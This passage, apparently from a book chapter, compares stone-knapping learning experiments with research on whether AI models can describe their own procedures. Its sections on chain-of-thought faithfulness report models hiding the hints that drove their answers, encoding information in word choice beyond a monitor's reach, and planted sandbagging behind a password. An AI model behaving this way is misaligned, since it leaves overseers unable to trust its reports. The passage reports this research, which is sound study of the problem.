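Speech made a much clearer difference to whether beginners kept to a method. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, gave 30 novices blocks of identical shape and size and asked them to copy an expert. The expert turned the core over after each flake and used the fresh scar as the platform for the next one. Ten novices could only watch, ten also had gestures, and ten had speech. The novices first worked alongside the expert and then alone.

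Afterwards, the researchers refitted the flakes to the cores and counted how many followed this alternating method:

| Group | Working with the expert | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation or emulation | 6% | 2% |
| Gesture | 59% | 5% |
| Speech | 80% | 53% |

The expert managed 93%. The gesture group could follow the method with the expert beside them but lost it almost entirely when they worked alone. Perhaps they were responding to the expert's prompts without grasping the rule behind them, whereas speech let the expert state the rule. The groups were small and varied a lot internally, but the gap between 53% and 5% is large.

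The three groups made almost the same number of flakes, between 341 and 357, but the imitation group needed 3,041 blows, more than twice as many as the speech group. Counting only the flakes would have missed this difference.

These results make those of Putt and colleagues less surprising. Morgan and colleagues read that experiment as showing that the verbal group copied the instructor's technique more accurately but lacked the skill to make it work. Speech may have passed on the method in both experiments, but a beginner can carry out the alternating method straight away, whereas shaping a biface takes practice.

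### Nobody to learn from

All of these experiments gave the beginners some information about knapping. Even Morgan's reverse-engineering group had seen flakes and read that striking a core with a hammerstone produces them. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) tried to remove all of this information.

The experimenters tested 28 people in Germany, one at a time, for up to four hours. Each person was given a painted half-ball of glass, a river cobble, a block of granite, and a box containing a reward, with a rope holding its door shut. The experimenters never mentioned cutting and called everything "objects". They waited until after the session to ask what the person had known about stone tools.

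Of the 28 participants, 25 said they had known no knapping technique beforehand, and all 25 used at least one. Of these, 22 made and used cutting tools without any hint. Two people had not known that stone tools existed. One set the glass on the concrete floor and hit it with the cobble, and the other struck the edge of the glass against the granite. They made their first cutting tools after about 21 and 23 minutes.

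People tried an average of about 18 other solutions before making their first sharp edge, so the answer wasn't obvious from the puzzle. But the material helped, because glass breaks predictably and the half-balls came with workable edges. *Controlled experiments in lithic technology and function* (Marreiros, Pereira and Iovita, 2020) describes machine tests in which flint, basalt and obsidian followed much the same rules as glass. Using glass is therefore probably not a serious problem, though natural stones have cracks and awkward shapes that the half-balls lacked.

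Snyder and colleagues do not claim that their participants became skilled. The participants' flakes had shallower platforms than Oldowan ones, and experienced knappers' flakes look different from beginners'. The experiment shows that modern people can find the basic techniques alone, and one clear case was enough to show that. Teaching could still make learning much faster. The result does not contradict that of Morgan and colleagues, who measured how well people did after five minutes, not whether they could have managed by themselves.

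The result also doesn't extend to every stone tool. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* notes that a person can strike a single cutting flake in almost no time, while modern knappers need long practice to master later tools, even with plenty of teaching.

### Eighty hours of handaxes

Pargeter, Khreisheh and Stout (2019), in *Understanding stone tool-making skill acquisition*, measured how long that practice takes. They trained 17 beginners to make handaxes, large bifaces held in the hand, like those from Boxgrove in England, which are about 500,000 years old and unusually thin and regular. Nada Khreisheh, who had been knapping for ten years, attended every session and could teach however she liked. Six people dropped out before the final assessment, and the other 11 trained for 74 to 89 hours.

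The trainees' handaxes improved quickly over the first 30 hours or so. Progress then slowed and levelled off, and began to pick up again near the end of training. Even then, their handaxes were much thicker for their width than those from Boxgrove. From each person's progress, the researchers estimated that a perfect score would take a median of 225 hours, with a range of 121 to 441. These estimates are rough because they extend each person's curve well beyond the training period and progress had not been smooth.

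Beginners who scored higher on tests of planning and mental flexibility tended to make better handaxes early on, but the evidence was weak because there were so few participants. Later, those who practised more each day did better. The training used more than a tonne of flint.

All the trainees had the same kind of teaching, so the experiment can't show how much the teaching helped. It does show that there is a limit to what people can be taught quickly. Callahan's claim that students learn in a week what took him ten years may be right about the basics, but they would not be able to make a Boxgrove handaxe after a week of lessons.

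Learning to control the blow seems to be the slow part. *How Prediction Based on Sequence Detection in the Cerebellum* quotes a summary by Dietrich Stout and Erin Hecht of an experiment in which people trained for an average of 167 hours over 22 months. The trainees came to understand knapping more clearly but improved little in perception and movement. Pelegrin had expected this from watching himself and his pupils.

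### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in training time and task difficulty explain much of the disagreement. A beginner who has five minutes to learn to make simple flakes mainly needs to know where to strike, and a tutor can tell him. With four hours, he can work that out himself. A beginner making a biface soon has more correct advice than he can use, and from then on he mainly needs practice.

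Morgan and colleagues expected the gap between their conditions to grow at first with more time and to close only after long learning. Putt's groups had five hours, and by the end their bifaces were similar in shape. The gap may have closed, it may never have opened, or the groups may have been too small to show it. To find out, researchers would have to teach both an easy and a hard technique, with and without speech, and test people repeatedly over months. None of these experiments did that. Pargeter's came closest in length but had only one kind of teaching.

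The choice of measure also matters. Lombao and colleagues found that speech had a very large effect on the order in which people removed flakes. The verbal group removed only somewhat more stone per blow than the gesture group, and the difference was not significant. An experimenter who recorded only the second measure might have concluded that speech was unimportant.

### Habits in the waste

In two of these experiments, researchers found differences in the waste that they could not see in the finished bifaces or in the number of flakes. That is encouraging for archaeologists, who have far more waste than tools. But the researchers knew which pieces came from which group, while an archaeologist starting with a heap of flakes doesn't know how many ways of working produced it.

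The platform result from Putt's experiment is also weakened by the small number of knappers. The 18,149 waste pieces came from only 24 people, and flakes made by the same person resemble one another. Each group also practised together, and people were grouped partly by when they were free. A few people with strong habits could have shifted a group's average, whether or not they were taught with speech.

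In *Craftful Minds*, Hinrichs (2024) studied such personal habits. The plan was to look for them in prehistoric waste from Denmark, but the pandemic closed the museum collections, so Hinrichs used the work of three modern experts instead. Greg Nunn, Andreas Benke and Peter Wiking made copies of flint daggers and sickles from the Late Neolithic and Early Bronze Age. Hinrichs described how each man worked and then compared technical features of the flakes they left.

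The men differed more clearly in how they prepared the stone before a blow than in how they removed the flake. Hinrichs has a good explanation. Archaeologists usually study the most recognisable flakes, such as those from thinning a dagger, which look alike because the physics of fracture leaves little choice about how to make them. A knapper has more freedom in the small steps between these removals, when he trims and strengthens the edge, and there he tends to do what he learned and finds comfortable.

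The waste has other advantages over finished daggers. A skilled knapper can copy the shape of someone else's dagger, so two similar daggers may have different makers. If several people worked on one dagger in turn, the finished surface mainly shows the last person's work, but the early flakes might reveal an apprentice or a second craftsman.

The three knappers in Hinrichs's study had learned in different ways, which probably made them easier to tell apart than three pupils of one master. Hinrichs also knew who had made what, and acknowledged the risk of bias. The study included simulated archaeological assemblages that mixed flakes from different knappers, as many sites would, but the flakes still came from the same three people. A harder test would give an analyst unlabelled waste from an unknown number of knappers whose work the analyst had never seen.

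The platform is still a promising place to look. Putt's groups differed there, and so did Lombao's, whose verbal group usually struck on a fresh scar while the imitation group mostly struck on the untouched outer surface. Pope does not mention edge preparation in his description of Ishi at work. If Hinrichs is right, Ishi's own way of working would have been easiest to recognise in how he prepared the edge.

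### Skill and intention

Pargeter and colleagues tried to infer skill from finished handaxes. Khreisheh had scored each trainee from 0 to 5 while watching them work. The researchers trained a random forest, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict her scores from measurements of the handaxes. The six most useful measurements included the density of flake scars, the symmetry of the outline and the share of the edge flaked on both sides. The predictions differed from her scores by about half a point on average. The predicted scores for ten handaxes made by three experts were between 4.2 and 5.0.

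The researchers argue that their modelled scores predict how well people would eventually do better than the instructor's scores do. The first modelled scores correlated at 0.46 with the final ones, compared with only 0.08 for Khreisheh's first scores. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because both comparisons appear to use the model's own final scores as the measure of success, which favours the model. Also, with 11 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.46 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8.

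Low scores are also hard to interpret. Many of the beginners' failures would not count as handaxes in an archaeological collection. Pargeter and colleagues noticed that some resembled pieces from experiments where knappers removed flakes at random. A crude biface could therefore come from a beginner trying to make a handaxe or from someone who only wanted flakes. An archaeologist who studied only the recognisable handaxes would leave out most of the learners and overestimate how skilled people were.

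Snyder's experiment gives a clearer example of people making shapes they hadn't intended. Their used-up glass cores included eight radial ones, with scars running from the rim towards the middle, and several resembling the "choppers" that archaeologists describe from Oldowan sites. The participants only wanted a sharp edge to cut a rope, and the shape of the half-ball made some blows easier than others.

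Even a sharp flake can be made unintentionally. In 2023 Tomos Proffitt and colleagues described stones that wild long-tailed macaques in Thailand sometimes break by accident while cracking oil-palm nuts. The resulting flakes fall within the range of those that archaeologists attribute to early toolmakers. The researchers knew the flakes were accidental because people had watched the monkeys.

A flake or a simple core is therefore poor evidence of a plan by itself. That doesn't mean every Oldowan flake was an accident, since some early cores have long series of removals, with signs that the knapper kept the edge at a workable angle and repaired mistakes. The case for intention is much stronger at Boxgrove, where knappers prepared platforms and thinned the handaxes with soft hammers. Trainees with months of lessons found it hard to get such results on purpose, so people probably didn't often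 get them by chance.

### The easiest way and the expert's way

When several procedures would give the same result, experimenters often favour the simplest, as Callahan did with his Danish blades. Liu argues in *Variation Matters* that simplicity is a bad guide to what people did in the past. People copy steps that serve no purpose, and they keep old methods because new ones take effort to learn.

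Liu retells a story about a woman who always cut both ends off a ham before roasting it because her mother had. Her mother had done it because her pan was too small. Liu also cites research on Hadza bowmakers in which even experienced makers could not explain the mechanical effects of many features of their bows. An archaeologist looking for the most efficient procedure would leave out steps that people copy without knowing why, although these may be the best evidence of who learned from whom.

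Liu also addresses the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty experts have in setting aside what they know. Most published knapping experiments rely on one knapper, who is usually also the researcher. After years of practice, that person has favourite hammers, habitual movements and a settled idea of how to proceed. A mild example is Pelegrin's discomfort when making any handaxe other than the flat kind he had learned from Bordes. The results tend to appear as facts about stone toolmaking in general, though they may partly reflect one person's training.

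Liu therefore wants experimenters to include novices and hobbyists from different places, and to record how people work and what they notice as well as what they make. Snyder's results support this. The novices hit glass on the floor, swung it against the granite and sometimes threw it. Earlier experimenters had mostly taught people to hold the core in one hand and strike it with the other. Snyder and colleagues argue that those demonstrations steered people away from techniques they could have found themselves.

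But more variety makes it harder to tell what caused a result. Marreiros and colleagues complain that too many stone-tool experiments have few trials, no clear hypothesis and several things changing at once. They recommend more controlled tests, often with machines that can repeat the same blow. They expect a machine to show what a given force and angle do to a given stone, not to behave like an ancient knapper.

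The two approaches suit different questions, and Liu accepts that each can supply ideas for the other. A machine could test whether the platforms that Putt's non-verbal group prepared give more efficient flakes. To learn why that group prepared them differently, researchers would have to repeat the lessons with more groups, film the beginners' hands and ask them what they were trying to do. They would also need to check the answers against the film, since people can be wrong about their own technique.

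## Asking an AI model how it does something

Anyone can ask an AI model how it reached an answer, whereas no Folsom knapper is alive to explain how he fluted a point. The models discussed here are large language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train a neural network on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers to make it predict the text better, and it picks up skills that nobody designed or programmed step by step. To produce each token, the trained network computes further numbers, called *activations*.

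The archaeologist's evidence corresponds roughly to what a researcher can get from a model:

| In knapping | In an AI model |
|---|---|
| Finished point | Answer |
| Waste flakes, wear and accidents | Activations, written reasoning and errors |
| Practitioner who demonstrates and explains | Model that someone questions |
| Apprentice | Person or second model that learns from the account |

In some respects a model is easier to study than a knapper. Ishi could not strike the same flake twice, but researchers can run a model on the same question as often as they like, record its activations, change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

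Someone copying a knapper has the same kind of body as the knapper. Campbell could fill gaps in Pope's description from his own practice because his hands worked like Ishi's. A copyist can also rule out procedures that no human body could perform, such as pressing on a crutch with 300 kilograms of force. Someone trying to work out an AI model's procedure has no such guide, because a method that a person would find absurdly awkward, such as making many rough estimates at once, may suit a neural network well.

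Written reasoning also fits the table badly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer can depend on what they wrote, so the text is a process trace, like a waste flake from knapping. But unlike a flake, it reads like an explanation, and people tend to mistake it for a self-report.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

A model's explanation of how it does a simple sum can be very different from the method it uses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, adds 36 and 59. They looked for *features*, which are patterns in the model's activations that often correspond to something a person can recognise, and then traced how the features affected one another.

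Most people learn to add these numbers in two steps:

1. Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15. Write down 5 and carry 1.
2. Add the tens and the carried 1: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer is 95.

The model appears to follow two paths at the same time:

- One path deals with rough size. It combines something near 36 with something near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
- The other path deals only with last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, which the model seems to have memorised like an entry in an addition table.

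The model then needs the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. That is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this works whenever the rough estimate is off by less than five. The model doesn't need to carry the ten that the last-digit path leaves out, because the rough estimate already includes it.

The researchers asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They also traced how the model produced the 95 in this longer exchange and found the same features at work, so being in a conversation hadn't made it switch to the school method.

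The explanation describes a valid way to add, and anyone who follows it will get 95, so checking the answer can't show that the model added in a different way. This is equifinality, as with Crabtree's obsidian blades, except that here the wrong procedure came from the model whose skill was being studied.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying, but it learned to add through many small adjustments that improved its predictions. Human explanations can also come from convention, like the story about flaking hot stone with dripping water.

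The researchers tested part of their account by changing the model's activations. The feature for "6 + 9" was also active when the model read a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, and the model seemed to work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

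This shows that the last-digit feature matters, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also produces a one to carry. A better test on 36 + 59 would swap in a pair with nothing to carry, such as 1 + 2. If the model carried, it would no longer add the extra ten and would answer 83. If it used a separate estimate near 92, it would answer 93.

The two paths may also be only part of what happens. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish cases that worked. Not all models add this way, either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and concluded that they represent numbers along a kind of spiral and add by manipulating it. These caveats don't make it likely that Claude 3.5 Haiku added by carrying the one.

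The model had to answer in one word, so it couldn't write out the steps first. If it had written them out, it might really have carried the one, because it could have read the 1 back from its own text.

### Does written reasoning mention what drove the answer?

Researchers call this written working a *chain of thought*, and call it *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can mislead, and a test for each:

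- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers can add a cue that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions the cue.
- The model may need to write something in order to reach the answer, although the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can remove or alter parts of the text and see whether the answer suffers.
- The model may hide information in its exact choice of words. Researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

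No single test covers all of these. Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of them reports a full set.

Many of the published figures come from tests that give the model hints. Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

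Young then ran a similar test on 12 *open-weight* models, whose trained numbers anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not do clearly better.

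DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. The increase doesn't show that it had become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge applied a broader standard.

The choice of judge matters a lot. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) also ran the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning through a more lenient process, which accepted any passage with wording that matched the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three AI models.

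| Hint | Lenient process | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97% | 54% |
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 69% | 36% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60% | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 81% | 78% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 88% | 79% |
| All five | 83% | 70% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor. A model may write that a professor favours an answer and then present its own argument for that answer as though the professor had made no difference. The lenient method counts this as faithful because the reasoning mentions the professor. The stricter method is more useful for recovering a procedure, because an account that lists a tool but not what the tool did leaves out the important part. But Young did not check either method against human judgements. The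 choice of method also affects how models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the lenient method and seventh under the stricter one.

The figure for the earlier conversation may also be low because some answers changed by chance. Only about 11% of the answers changed with that hint. For any that changed by chance, there was no influence for the reasoning to mention, so the test would make the reasoning look less faithful than it was.

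Most of the acknowledgements were in the reasoning, not the final answer. In a rough keyword count, they appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. However, the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, which left little room for an explanation. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses much of the evidence.

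Tests that remove parts of the reasoning raise a different doubt. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test on 16 models that deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time. In most of the general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, depended more on their steps. But a step that isn't necessary may still have played a part, because a model can often reconstruct a missing line from the lines around it. The tasks, judging whether a review was favourable and solving mathematical word problems, were also fairly easy.

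*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that can't both have that answer, and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful, but not entirely so.

Newer models may leave less written evidence to examine. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI itself reported a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra by reading its reasoning, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning down.

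### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Hint tests become less informative as models get better at ignoring hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried another approach in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a medical patient, and asked each for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Other models, acting as predictors, then had to guess its judgement on a second case that differed in one or two details. The predictors guessed once with the explanation and once without it. If A is their accuracy, the score is:

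score = (A with explanation − A without) ÷ (1 − A without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it has added 9 of the 30 points available, so it scores 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained useful information.

Explanations from other models, however, helped almost as much. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower, and so provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The small advantage of a model's own explanations was consistent across all five families of models, which suggests that they draw a little on something an outsider doesn't have.

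Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all the predictors. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

This method is good at exposing a false account of which factors influence a model's answers. It would not have exposed the false account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, because it can't distinguish between procedures that always give the same answers. A predictor who believed that the model carried the one would still predict its sums correctly, as long as the model added correctly.

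Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found even less sign of self-knowledge. They asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or lie under pressure, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The predictions were no more accurate than when the models were asked about capable AI agents in general. Asking about the model itself mainly made the predictions more flattering. Only Mayne and colleagues found an advantage, perhaps because they asked about particular decisions rather than rates of behaviour.

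### Planting a rule and asking about it

Researchers can judge a self-report more easily if they already know what it should contain. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) arranged this by further training (*fine-tuning*) two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on a smaller set of examples.

They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. The options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher weighted total. Suppose, leaving out the other three attributes, that Macbeth's weights were 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height:

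- A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height gets 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.8 = 40.
- A flat that scores 0.5 for light and 0.1 for height gets 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.1 = 36.

Macbeth takes the first flat, even though he dislikes high ceilings. The models were trained on 50 such choices for each character without being given the weights behind them.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were actually using. The estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

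This set-up rules out the easiest ways to answer correctly. The models couldn't rely on common sense, because a random rule is as likely to favour small flats as large ones. Without the fine-tuning, their reports barely correlated with the same weights (0.10 and −0.01). The models also couldn't infer a rule from their past choices, because those were in other conversations. Clark's technical research on blades has a similar advantage.

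Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The reports now accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights (the squared correlation), compared with 25% to 29% before this training. The researchers note that the best correlation anyone has found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

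The reports may still not come from introspection. Training could have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes natural light" alongside the tendency to choose bright flats, and the model could be repeating that fact. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats the question as open.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) separates the weights that researchers tried to plant in a model, the weights that its choices reveal, and the weights that it reports. The paper counts a report as faithful only to the extent that it matches the choices. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models' behaviour drifted after they were trained on fixed explanations, and their explanations matched the new behaviour better than they matched the training examples. This is evidence against simple memorisation, at least for those models, because a model that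 had only memorised a description should keep repeating it even after its behaviour changed.

Even with better controls, the weights would still summarise only which options a model prefers, not how it computes the preference. A model could correctly report that natural light matters twice as much as ceiling height, even if it doesn't multiply or add anything the way the formula does. Similarly, a knapper might correctly report that he cares more about a thin point than a long one, and still be wrong about how he thins it.

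### Training a model to describe its own workings

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to asking about the computation itself. They used other methods to find out what happened inside a model, then trained a copy of the model to state the same findings in words.

In one task, the copy had to predict how the original's answer would be affected if researchers changed some of its activations. For example, the original might be completing the sentence "Paris is the capital of". The researchers would replace some of its activations with those it had produced for "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changed from France to Italy. In another task, the original answered a multiple-choice question with a hint, and the copy had to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The table gives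 the share of explanations of the model Qwen3-8B that were completely correct.

| Model giving the explanation | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64% | 83% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would make a difference in only 8.6% of cases, when it actually made a difference in about half. This agrees with the hint tests on written reasoning. Training corrected much of the problem and worked better on a copy of Qwen than on an unrelated model.

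Li and colleagues call this advantage *privileged access*. On the hint task, the advantage may simply arise because a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer by going through the question itself, with and without the hint. Similarly, a knapper can pick up the stone and tell an observer where he would strike next without knowing why. This explanation works less well for the changed activations, which would rarely have occurred when the copy processed ordinary text.

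A third task suggests that how well one model explains another depends on their similarity, not on their being the same model. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what the features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100, two close relatives scored 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. A much larger Llama model scored 64, or 74 after the researchers trained a way to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format.

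A model trained like this can also learn the mistakes in its training answers. For the third task, those answers came from automatic descriptions of features, and Li and colleagues found errors in them. The answers for the other two tasks came from experiments and are much more reliable, but they show only whether a change affects the output, not the whole procedure. Li and colleagues advise checking the model's explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

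### From planted rules to ordinary skills

Plunkett and colleagues also tested whether training on planted rules helped models report preferences that researchers had not planted. They used 100 characters who had not appeared in the fine-tuning. To choose a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, the models had to use whatever preferences they already attributed to him. The training raised the correlation between the weights the models reported and those they actually used from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

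This is the best evidence here that the ability carries over to something a model learned in ordinary training. But common sense can help a model guess what Jean Valjean would want, so this test lacks the control that made the planted rules convincing. The training may also have partly taught the models how to express a preference as a number. The new task was very similar to the old one, with five attributes and a choice between two options, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test any other kind of process.

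Other results suggest that the carry-over is narrow. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make specific predictions, but the improvement did not transfer broadly. The training also changed the behaviour that the models were supposed to predict.

Learning a rule can make a model worse at reporting it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to avoid certain ingredients. Its rate of following the rule rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the rule on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The failure was specific to listing the constraints, and the model still had some access to the rule, since its self-reports were more accurate than a *probe*, a simple statistical tool that reads information from activations.

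How researchers ask a question can therefore affect the answer. In another example, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in exercises about their internal states, and that versions trained not to refuse did better. In Collins's terms, some of what a model fails to report may be relational, so a poor report doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

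*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work by Ferrara in which probes could detect that researchers had tampered with a model's activations even when the model's own reports were unreliable. The ingredient experiment had the opposite result, so neither probing a model's activations nor asking the model is always better.

Some researchers are trying to make reporting more general. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), they planted different behaviours in many copies of a model, such as solving mathematics problems correctly only if the user supplies a password. They then trained a single add-on to describe the behaviour of whichever copy they attached it to, and tested it on copies they had not used in training. The add-on can't succeed by memorising one description. But the researchers chose and planted these behaviours, and a skill learned in ordinary training may be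 harder to describe.

For now, a self-report is most useful as a hypothesis, one of the uses Plunkett and colleagues suggest. It can supply the first step of a proposed procedure called replicate-and-check, but it needs independent evidence before anyone accepts it.

Researchers could test self-knowledge more directly by trying to train two copies of a model to add in different ways, one by carrying and the other by combining a rough estimate with a last digit, and then asking both how they add. If both answered that they carried the one, the explanation would clearly be generic. But examples of correct sums would not be enough to teach either method, because both give the same totals. The researchers would have to look at the activations to find out which method each copy had learned.

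## Rebuilding a model's procedure from its internal workings

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out how a neural network performs a task by studying its activations and its weights (the numbers set by training), without relying on the network's own explanation. They run the network on many inputs and look for patterns in the activations. They use these patterns to propose a *circuit*, a part of the network that carries out a particular computation, and describe that computation as a formula or a series of steps.

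Researchers then test the proposal with *interventions*, deliberately changing activations to see whether the output changes as the proposal predicts. For example, they can blank out a part that should matter, and then one that shouldn't. They can also replace some activations with the values their formula gives. If the network still answers correctly, the formula has captured what the rest of the network uses from those activations.

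The method has gone furthest on very small networks that do only one thing.

### Adding on a clock face

Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. This is *modular addition*, in which you add the numbers, divide by 12 and keep the remainder. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to do it with 113 in place of 12.

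The network was a *transformer*, the design behind most large language models, but with only one layer. Its *attention* part gathers information about the two numbers, and 512 simple units called *neurons* then process it. The researchers entered the numbers as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6. They trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs. It quickly memorised those but could answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

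By then, the researchers concluded, the network was adding angles:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The network stores the angle as a cosine and a sine.
2. It combines the two angles using standard trigonometric formulas:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
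3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for several values of k, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The answer 1 scores cos 0° = 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 score cos 30° ≈ 0.87.

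With 113 hours, one circle would score the right answer barely above some wrong ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the remedy as using several circles, each with its own frequency. Nanda's network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with k = 14, almost as much as the correct one, but −0.99 with k = 35. Only the correct answer gets the top score on every circle.

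Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. They broke the network's trained numbers down into waves and found that only a few frequencies were strong. A formula using a single frequency closely described each of 433 of the 512 neurons. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the network was just as accurate, and its *loss*, a finer measure of error, rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss greatly. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

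This is strong evidence that the network uses these five circles, but weaker evidence that it multiplies sines and cosines in the second step. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Nanda's team could not isolate that multiplication inside the network.

### The Pizza procedure

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this procedure the *Clock* and described an alternative. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply information about the two numbers together. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it could only add the numbers' positions. Both learned to answer every pair correctly.

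The network with fixed attention seemed to use a procedure they called the *Pizza*, because it works inside the circle instead of on its rim:

1. Place both numbers on the circle, as in the Clock.
2. Find the point halfway between them.
3. Double the direction of that point, measured as an angle, to get the position of the answer.

The midpoint lies either halfway between the two angles or opposite that point. Doubling the midpoint's angle removes the ambiguity, because angles 180° apart become 360° apart, which is the same direction. The table compares the two procedures on a 12-hour clock.

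| Sum | Clock: total angle | Clock's answer | Pizza: midpoint's direction | Midpoint's distance from centre | Direction doubled | Pizza's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 30° | 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 30° | 1 |
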